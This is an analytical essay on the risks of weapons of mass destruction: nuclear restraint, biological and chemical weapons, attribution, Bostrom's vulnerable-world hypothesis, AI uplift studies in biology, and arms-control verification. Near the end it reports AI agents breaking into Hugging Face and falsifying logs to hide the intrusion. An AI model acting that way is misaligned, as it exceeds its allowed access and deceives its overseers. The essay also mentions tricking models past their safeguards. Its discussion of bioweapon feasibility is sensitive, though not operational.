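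People closer to power seem to be more restrained. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified American war games from the Cold War, in which officials and military officers played the decision-makers. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. They knew more than the public about what nuclear weapons do, but they were also aware that they were playing a game.

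Presidents also vary in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. In April 1972 Richard Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use a nuclear bomb than only attack North Vietnam's dikes. Kissinger replied that this would be too much, and Nixon did not order it. Nixon may not have meant it seriously. If he did, either Kissinger or his own second thoughts stopped him, and a poll of the public would not have detected either influence.

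### Why armies have avoided biological weapons

Biological weapons are slow, and their effects depend on the weather and on how the victims behave, so an army can't easily plan an advance around them. They have also harmed the countries that had them. After Japan spread disease in the Chinese province of Zhejiang in 1942, thousands of its own soldiers reportedly fell ill when they entered the area. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

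President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons added little for a country with a nuclear arsenal, and that renouncing them might discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap way to kill many people. Most countries later joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Soviet planners evidently thought the weapons might be useful in some kinds of war. The American judgement that they were nearly useless was therefore not the only reasonable one, even with the technology of the 1970s.

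Many experts still think conventional weapons are a better choice for most attackers. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) concludes from interviews, a survey and a workshop with specialists that conventional weapons are usually easier to get, use and control. The specialists interviewed doubted that AI would change most attackers' interest in biological weapons, even if it lowered some technical barriers. But this judgement covers only the next five to ten years, and it assumes biological weapons remain hard to control.

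An attacker that could better control a weapon's effects or protect its own people from them would have less reason to hold back. Suppose an epidemic would kill 1% of the victim's population and then spread back to kill 0.5% of the attacker's. If the attacker could protect nine-tenths of its people, its losses would fall to about 0.05%. If the two countries had equal populations, the attacker would then lose one person for every 20 it killed, instead of one for every two.

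Such protection would be hard to arrange in secret. A government that suddenly vaccinated its whole population against a rare disease would attract attention, and the disease might still spread to its allies or mutate enough to evade the vaccine. General protection, such as clean indoor air, would raise less suspicion because every country has peaceful reasons to want it. It also protects potential victims, so it probably reduces the danger if many countries have it. If only one country has it, it could work like a missile shield and reduce the harm that country would suffer from launching an attack.

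### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria's civil war provides the best recent evidence of what happens when a government expects only weak punishment. In August 2012 President Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons there would cross a red line. A year later, government forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The United States estimated that more than 1,400 died.

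Obama prepared to bomb Syria but first asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. The British parliament had already voted against joining an attack. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

The Global Public Policy Institute, a research organisation in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war by early 2019, about nine-tenths of them after Ghouta. It attributed 98% of all the attacks to the government. Most involved chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin and has many civilian uses, so possessing it is little evidence of a weapons programme.

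Syria seems to have responded to the 2013 threat of an American attack by giving up most of the weapons that might provoke one, while continuing to use a weapon that probably wouldn't. The threat may have saved many lives by removing large stocks of nerve agents, but the government also learned from it roughly how much it could do without being punished.

International investigators publicly held the government responsible for several attacks, and Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end their mandate in 2017. In terms of the model, the chance of identification was high but the chance of a serious response was low, so anonymity wasn't the government's main protection.

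Punishing the Syrian government for chemical attacks had mixed results. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, but chlorine attacks continued. After an attack killed about 43 people in Douma a year later, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites connected with chemical weapons. Confirmed attacks then became rare, but the government had already recaptured most of the rebel areas around Damascus, so it also had less reason to use gas.

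The Syrian case shows that a norm supported by a nearly universal treaty may fail to restrain a government that is fighting for survival, has a powerful protector and faces opponents who can't retaliate with chemical weapons. It doesn't show that new technology caused the attacks, since chlorine was the first major poison gas of the First World War.

### Attacks that are hard to trace

A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the attacker expects the victim to find out who was responsible, a process called attribution. Drones, cyberattacks and terrorist groups might let a government attack without appearing to do so.

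In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Lieber and Press argue that a government that did this could not rely on staying anonymous. They examined how often investigators had identified the groups behind past terrorist attacks. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?*, their data covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008.

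| Attacks | Share traced to the perpetrators |
|---|---|
| Worldwide, with high casualties | 73% |
| On the soil of the United States or a major ally, with ten or more deaths | 97% |

Investigators would still have to trace the group to the government that armed it. Lieber and Press think this would be fairly easy, because most groups have only one or two sponsors. A government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it knew well, and those close ties would help investigators identify the government. They add that investigators rely mainly on informants, intercepted calls and tips from allies, so gaps in the ability to trace nuclear material matter less than many officials suggest.

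The 97% figure is encouraging, but it measures how often investigators identified a terrorist group, and many groups want credit for their attacks. A government using a group to carry out an attack would try much harder to hide its role. Lieber and Press also relied on a short list of suspects. In 2013 they thought Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Since then Iran has accumulated a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and the United States has put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

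*Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, is more cautious, calling the prospects for deterring anonymous nuclear attacks uncertain. A president would want very strong evidence before retaliating with nuclear weapons, and might not get it quickly.

Deterrence can work even when attribution is uncertain, though. If a government would gain 12 units from an attack and lose 50 from punishment, a 24% chance of punishment cancels the expected gain. If punishment would destroy the country, a loss of 1,000 units, a 1.2% chance is enough. Deniable weapons are therefore more likely to tempt governments into limited attacks than into nuclear ones, unless the leader is almost sure of escaping blame.

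Drones can hide who launched an attack, but they leave wreckage that can help identify the attacker. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, but the United States and several European governments blamed Iran, partly because the weapons were of Iranian design. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia openly retaliated with military force. The disguise convinced few people, but it may have made it easier not to respond. As commercial parts become more common in drones, wreckage may reveal less.

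Hackers can plant false clues more easily. During the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, a cyberattack disabled computers with code that resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers found signs of forgery within weeks, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. If a cyberattack released poison gas from a chemical plant, two years would be a long time to wait before responding, but a government that retaliated at once might attack the wrong country.

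Biological attacks may be the hardest to trace, because the attacker can be far away before anyone falls ill. The FBI took almost seven years to name the army scientist it held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, and a scientific panel later questioned the strength of some of its evidence. The letters killed five people, fewer than the ten deaths required for Lieber and Press's second category. Officials may not even realize that an attack has taken place. When people in Oregon fell ill in 1984, health officials suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned that it was an attack about a year later, after the leader of the sect responsible accused some of his followers.

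## More people able to use destructive weapons

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, so only a few people can order their use. A technology that let thousands of people kill on a comparable scale could be very dangerous even if almost none of them wanted to. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

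| People able to attack | Yearly chance that each attacks | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |

Each person in the second row is one-tenth as likely to attack, but there are a thousand times as many of them, so the expected number of attacks rises from one a century to one a year.

The 63% figure assumes that each person's chance of attacking is independent of everyone else's. Suppose instead that there is only a 10% chance that the weapon works for anybody, and that if it does, each person has a 0.1% yearly chance of using it. Each person's overall chance is still 0.01%, but the chance of an attack in the first year falls to about 10%. If the weapon does work, the world can expect about ten attacks a year. Attackers may also copy each other. If each attack inspires half of another on average, one attack leads to an average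 of two in total, including the first.

People also differ greatly in how much they want to kill. If ten of the 10,000 each had a 10% yearly chance of attacking and the rest had none, the chance of an attack would be about 65%, almost the same as before. But a government that could identify those ten would remove the danger, whereas it would have to watch all 10,000 if they were equally likely to attack.

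People who gain the ability might also differ from those who already have it. Most people with advanced biological skills spent years in training, and they have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. Newcomers might have none of these restraints, but they might also be less competent. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how likely each person would be to carry out an attack. If each of the 10,000 were ten times less likely to do so than in the table, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 10%, and if each were ten times more likely, an attack would be almost certain.

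### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has not drawn one because of luck, not careful policy.

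Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, some of the students it expelled would have worked out why. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Before long, any science student could have destroyed a city, and a few people would have done so. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments respond by confiscating glass and batteries and watching everybody.

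The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and countries can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

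He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What causes the devastation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike" |
| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
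| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions, he expects civilisation would probably last only a few years.

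The number of actors matters much less in the "safe first strike" case, because leaders with ordinary motives might attack, whereas only someone with very unusual values would release a doomsday pathogen. Two governments could therefore be more dangerous than thousands of biologists able to make such a pathogen. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, nuclear weapons were easier to destroy, and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever superpower struck first would have escaped mostly unharmed, so fear of the other striking first could have pushed either into war. He adds that a technology might make land or raw materials so valuable that a nuclear attack would bring large economic gains.

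### Objections to the hypothesis

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It would be hard to disprove because it isn't tied to a particular technology or date. However long civilisation survives, the dangerous technology might still be undiscovered.

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He doubted the common claim that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, because he had never seen data showing this. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. This is too strong, since in 2015 an airline pilot killed 149 other people by flying his plane into a mountain. But the researcher Anders Sandberg, whom Hanson also quoted, looked for a strong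 trend in the damage small actors do and found none.

This is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but weaker evidence against a sudden one. The history of explosives before 1945 gave no reason to expect that a single bomb could destroy a city. Hanson also complained that Bostrom looked harder for new benefits of stronger government than for its new dangers.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so mass surveillance could add to their number. If surveillance caught 90% of would-be attackers but made ten times as many people want to attack, it would not reduce the number who get through. His main example is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of this effect is unknown.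 He also doubts that invention is as random as drawing from an urn, and proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest real example of a group in the apocalyptic residual. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe it should hasten the end of the world. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the sect was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a doctor.

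Even so, the biological programme failed. Between 1990 and 1993 the sect repeatedly released what it hoped were deadly agents in and around Tokyo, apparently without making anybody ill. Members who accidentally exposed themselves were also unharmed. The sect had more success with sarin, a chemical weapon. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that the sect's sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500.

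Bleek thinks the biological attacks would have failed for several reasons, so solving one problem probably wouldn't have been enough. The sect particularly lacked tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing something rather than reading about it. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, studied the sect with colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), partly by interviewing its former leaders. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives his view that chemical weapons are more accessible because a trained chemist can follow written instructions, whereas biology requires more hands-on experience. Asahara, however, decided that American officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

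The person who sent anthrax through the American post in 2001 had the skill that Aum lacked. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* describes the sender as a highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefence laboratory, though some of the FBI's evidence remains in doubt. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The sender had much of the ability needed to kill on the vast scale Aum wanted, but may not have wanted to, since some of the letters warned readers about the anthrax or told them to take an antibiotic.

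After these attacks, several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such a weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years have passed without such an attack. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of going that long without one would have been only 7%. At 2% a year, it would have been 60%. The record is evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, but a risk of 2% a year would still be serious. Danzig's team compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which many chambers prove harmless but some are loaded (CNAS (2011)).

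### Why such attacks are rare

Lack of skill is one explanation. Suppose an attack requires success at five stages, and a group has a 40% chance at each, so its overall chance of success is about 1%. If new technology doubled the group's chance at two of the stages, its overall chance would rise to about 4%, and doubling it at all five would raise the overall chance to about 33%. But groups can learn from failure and try again, as Aum did for several years.

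Organisation is another obstacle. A group large enough to include the right experts is harder to hide, and members may refuse to help or go to the police. Asahara's whims drove much of Aum's programme, and its members tended to lose interest when a project became technically difficult. Fear of discovery also limited where the sect could look for materials and advice.

Most violent groups also have little reason to want such weapons. They usually want territory, supporters or concessions from a government, and a plague might kill the people they claim to represent. Guns and ordinary bombs are cheaper and more reliable.

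AI might weaken these explanations to different degrees. It could most easily replace expert advice. This would also help with organisation, because a lone attacker would no longer have to recruit a scientist who might inform on them. It would do less for a group that already had experts but no suitable laboratory. It would not by itself give most people a reason to kill at random.

### A laboratory test of AI assistance

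*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Neither group had a teacher.

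| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. But the participants with AI tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

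The result surprised specialists and superforecasters, who had predicted in a separate survey that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Beginners may have done poorly partly because they couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. For example, models often gave incorrect answers in a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to explain in words.

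The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no dangerous help. So few people completed the core tasks that if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Beginners with AI did better than beginners with only the internet, and even better than experts. The two studies are compatible if AI is now better at supplying knowledge than at teaching hands-on skills.

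### Later models and skilled users

AI companies have released much more capable models since the trial ended in August 2025. Four new leading models came out while it was running, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. People may also have become better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model spot a problem. Software that guides users through each step, or laboratory equipment that needs less human skill, could help beginners more than a better chatbot.

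But the trial also made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials to participants, who didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide what they were doing.

The trial can't show how much AI would help trained scientists. METR expects it to be much harder to test whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define. Experts can ask AI better questions and notice bad answers. A smaller proportional improvement in their chances could also matter more. For example, tripling a beginner's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% would add 0.2 percentage points, while doubling a trained biologist's chance from 10% to 20% would add 10 points, as much as helping 50 beginners.

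Making laboratory work easier doesn't raise the chance of an attack in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. The smaller increase makes sense if many outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who already have the skills, and if most beginners have no wish to cause one.

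### What AI developers report

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

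Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives more reason to worry about skilled attackers. It says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with plenty of resources. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The two statements are consistent, since a model could speed up an existing weapons programme without helping it invent anything new. Both are Anthropic's judgements about its own product, and outsiders can't easily check them.

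The danger such a model adds depends on who can use it without safeguards. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, 80,000 Hours expects large companies and powerful governments to control the AI systems most able to create new weapons. Terrorists might still steal a model, trick it into ignoring its safeguards, or use one that its developer lets anyone download. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, 73% of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The question didn't separate how likely respondents thought this was from how bad it would be.

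### When threats of retaliation fail

Nuclear retaliation requires a target, but Aum's members lived among the people they attacked, so the sect had no separate homeland that a government could threaten to bomb. An attacker who wants to die has even less to fear, and may also be hard to identify.

Some groups are easier to deter than others. Islamic State governed territory that it could lose. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, expected his followers to survive the apocalypse, so he was not indifferent to death. A group's suppliers and financial backers may fear prison even if its leader doesn't. A high chance of failure may also deter someone who is willing to die for a cause.

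But the threat of arrest can also provoke an attack. In 1990, when Aum's leaders thought a police raid was coming, they dismantled their weapons facilities. In March 1995 they again expected a raid, but this time they attacked the Tokyo underground, apparently to distract the police. A government that expects to lose its missiles faces a similar pressure to "use it or lose it".

A government that can't deter a group has a strong reason to stop it early, possibly on weak evidence. If an attack would do 100 times as much harm as a raid to prevent it, a 1% suspicion could seem enough to justify the raid. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney took this view, saying that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. A government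 that followed this rule would raid about 99 innocent targets for every guilty one. It would also have more suspects as more people became able to build such weapons.

Most such raids would not involve weapons of mass destruction, but the group may be in a country that has them. The Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2003 included the fear that Saddam Hussein might give such weapons to terrorists. The same fear about a nuclear-armed country could have much worse results. In May 2011 American troops entered Pakistan without permission and killed Osama bin Laden. Later that year, *The Atlantic* reported that Pakistan feared the Americans might come for its nuclear weapons next and had begun moving them more often, sometimes in ordinary delivery vans with little protection. If the report is right, the raid made Pakistan's nuclear weapons easier for terrorists to steal.

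## Technologies that make use less likely

New technology has also removed reasons to use weapons of mass destruction. Faster progress makes their use more likely overall only if these effects are weaker than the dangerous ones or come too late.

### Forces that can survive an attack

In the early 1950s American nuclear bombers stood at a few known bases. In a RAND study, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues warned that a surprise attack could destroy most of the bombers based overseas. That vulnerability gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike first and the United States a reason to act quickly in a crisis. Both reasons became weaker after November 1960, when the submarine USS George Washington began the first patrol with Polaris nuclear missiles and part of the American arsenal was from then on hidden at sea.

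The worst confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union, over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, came when the Soviet Union had few missiles that could survive an American attack. After both countries had large, secure forces, around the end of the 1960s, no crisis between them clearly came as close to war. This fits the theory, but the two governments also settled their dispute over Berlin and improved their communications, so submarines can't be the full explanation.

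Submarines later brought back some of the danger, once their missiles were accurate enough to destroy silos.

### Satellites, seismographs and inspectors

Arms control became much easier once governments could check compliance from a distance. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and underwater. They left out underground tests, largely because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Seismographs have since made most of those inspections unnecessary. In 2006 an international network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton.

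Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union verify limits on each other's missiles. Their 1972 agreements limited silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could count, and both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and tore the radar down. During the same years it was hiding a huge biological weapons programme, which no satellite could identify and no inspector had a right to visit. The contrast suggests that verification improved compliance.

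But verification can't sustain an agreement when governments lose interest in it. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met that November, they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

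Inspectors can also learn too much, which makes governments reluctant to admit them. Physicists at Princeton have tried to solve this problem with a test that confirms a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. The owner secretly loads each of many neutron detectors with a starting count, chosen so that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead bring every detector to the same total. The inspector sees a uniform image if the warhead matches a reference warhead and an uneven one if it doesn't. The inspector also decides at random which detectors go with which warhead, so the owner can't tailor the counts to a fake. The physicists showed in 2016 that the method works on metal cubes, but it is still far from ready for real weapons.

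### Locks on warheads

Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code, and newer ones disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in Europe in 1962, two years after a group of American congressmen visiting Europe found nuclear bombs loaded on allied countries' aircraft, with a lone American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with one. Soviet submarines near Cuba in 1962 had no comparable locks on their nuclear torpedoes. One captain reportedly wanted to prepare his for firing, and another officer talked him out of it.

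Engineers also made accidental nuclear explosions less likely. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a later government review concluded that a single switch had prevented one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 set off the ordinary explosives inside several bombs and scattered plutonium, but caused no nuclear explosion.

A code lock stops a thief or a rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon, but not a president who has the code. It can also weaken deterrence, because an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing the few people who know the code. Britain has left such locks off its submarine missiles partly for this reason.

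### Making biological attacks achieve less

A contagious disease spreads as long as each infected person infects more than one other on average. In a standard epidemic model, a disease that each infected person initially passes to an average of three others eventually infects about 94% of a population. If clean air, masks or vaccines halve transmission, it infects about 58%. If they cut transmission by 70%, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak fades out.

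Early detection helps because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak detected 15 days sooner is 1/32 the size. Testing sewage can reveal a disease before many people see a doctor, as it did with polio in London and New York in 2022.

Air disinfection has the most mixed record. During a measles epidemic in Philadelphia in 1941, about 13% of susceptible pupils in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Trials elsewhere found much smaller benefits, perhaps because children also infected each other on buses and at home. To work reliably, the lamps would have to be in most places where people meet.

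Vaccines have a far stronger record. Vaccination and case tracing ended natural smallpox in 1977. Companies had Covid-19 vaccines ready within a year of the virus's discovery, and researchers at Imperial College London estimated that these prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year of use. But the eradication of smallpox also ended routine vaccination against it, so most people born since then have no immunity. The Soviet Union reportedly went on producing smallpox as a weapon. After 2001 the United States bought enough vaccine for its whole population, which makes the disease much less useful for attacking Americans.

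These measures mainly reduce the damage an attack would do. They make an attack less likely only if the attacker knows about them and cares. A military planner would probably look for another weapon, while a sect that expects the end of the world might keep trying, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

### Could AI help rivals trust each other?

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* proposes several uses of AI that could remove causes of war, and describes AI arms inspectors and automated negotiation as among the most promising. An AI inspector could examine a rival's secret data, report only whether the rival was keeping an agreement, and then erase what it had seen. It might also prove that a state had a secret weapon without revealing how the weapon worked. In the earlier example, such proof would let B make the higher offer that prevents war.

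Negotiation is harder to fix. Each government could tell an AI mediator the worst deal it would accept, and the mediator could look for an overlap, but each would still gain by exaggerating its demands. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no mediator can find every worthwhile deal when both sides have private information, can refuse to take part, and receive no outside subsidy. An AI mediator would do better if it could also verify the governments' claims.

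AI might also make preventive war less likely by enforcing promises. In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, war was worth 6 to the declining side and 2 to the rising side. A binding promise to give the declining side 60% of the prize in every period would also be worth 6 to it, and would leave the rising side with 4. After the shift, however, the rising side could get 5 by fighting, compared with 4 by keeping the promise. An AI arbiter would therefore have to control something worth more than 1 to the rising side, such as a large deposit, and be able to take it away from a state that was by then much stronger.

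Rivals could trust such systems only if each was sure that the program did not secretly favour anyone, that it was receiving genuine data, and that its reports leaked no other information. None of this is possible yet with large AI models, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide it. Using an AI inspector that behaved this way would be worse than having no inspector, and even a trustworthy one would miss undiscovered data centres.

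The technology that would do most to protect countries from attack may arrive last. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* predicts that AI will first make it quick to write software with mathematical proofs of its security. Verification systems that reveal only selected facts would follow, then much greater manufacturing capacity, and finally large numbers of verifiably defensive weapons. This order assumes that each step depends on earlier ones. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* similarly expects the risk of war to rise before AI tools for preventing it are effective and trusted.

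### Does faster progress help or harm?

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 10 years and protection against it in 30, leaving 20 dangerous years. If everything happened twice as fast, the dangerous period would last only 10 years. But if only half of the 20-year gap is research, and the rest is installing equipment, training people and negotiating treaties, doubling the speed of research would shorten the gap only to 15 years. If new weapons also doubled the risk in each of those years, the total risk would equal that of 30 of the original years.

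Forecasts offer some support for the idea of a temporary dangerous period. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses the 2022 forecasting tournament to estimate the yearly chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity. The estimates assume that neither transformative AI nor extinction from another cause comes first.

| Period | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
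|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.41% | 0.06% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.13% | 0.05% |

The experts expect a large fall after 2050, but nobody asked them how much of it would come from better protection. Clancy points out that research responds to visible threats. In 2020, roughly 4–5% of scientific papers were about Covid-19. But research can respond this way only if people notice the threat and survive it.

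Under "differential technological development", a principle Bostrom proposed in 2002, governments and funders would speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones, so that the protection came first. For example, they might fund better air filters before research that makes viruses easier to design.

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could separate useful from harmful technology for long, and thought secrecy might work for about five years. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if transformative AI is near. The principle also doesn't require anyone to stop dangerous research, because funding protection earlier may be enough. It works best for things like air filters, which help almost nobody attack, but is much harder to apply to missile defence or ocean sensors, which can protect one country by exposing another.

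*AI takeoff and nuclear war* favours a lasting slowdown of AI, if anyone could arrange one, but warns that progress might be more explosive after a temporary general pause, or that some states might continue developing AI in secret.

### Clancy's model

Clancy also gives a simple model in which faster science favours defence even if nobody chooses which technologies to develop. Large organisations, such as the US government, get every new capability at once, and everyone else gets it *T* years later. Only small groups use capabilities to attack. If the stock of capabilities grows at a yearly rate *g*, and shares *s* and *o* of them are useful for defence and offence, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

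*s*(1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup> / *o*

A higher *g* raises this ratio, because defenders are always *T* years ahead and faster science puts more discoveries into those years. The main assumption is that faster science doesn't shorten *T*. The table shows what happens if *s* and *o* are equal.

| Yearly growth | Delay before small groups catch up | Defensive capabilities for each offensive one |
|---|---|---|
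| 2% | 20 years | 1.49 |
| 4% | 20 years | 2.19 |
| 4% | 10 years | 1.48 |
| 4% | 5 years | 1.22 |

If growth doubles and the delay halves, defenders gain nothing. If the delay shrinks further, they lose.

AI could have this effect by giving small groups early access to a fraction *x* of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. The ratio then becomes

*s* / (*o* × [*x* + (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup>])

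(Clancy's printed formula has 1 in place of the first *x*, apparently by mistake.) For any fixed *x* below 1, faster science still helps. But if the same AI that raises growth from 2% to 4% also raises *x* from 0 to 0.5, the ratio falls from 1.49 to 1.37.

The assumption of a fixed delay is plausible for technologies that need factories or large teams, such as nuclear weapons, which only governments have built. The assumption is less plausible for software, which anyone can copy. The model also covers only small attackers. If governments attack too, both sides get new capabilities at the same time, and the ratio is *s*/*o* however fast science advances. The model therefore gives no reason to worry less about disarming strikes or preventive war. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a single pathogen could do more harm than a hundred minor defences could prevent.

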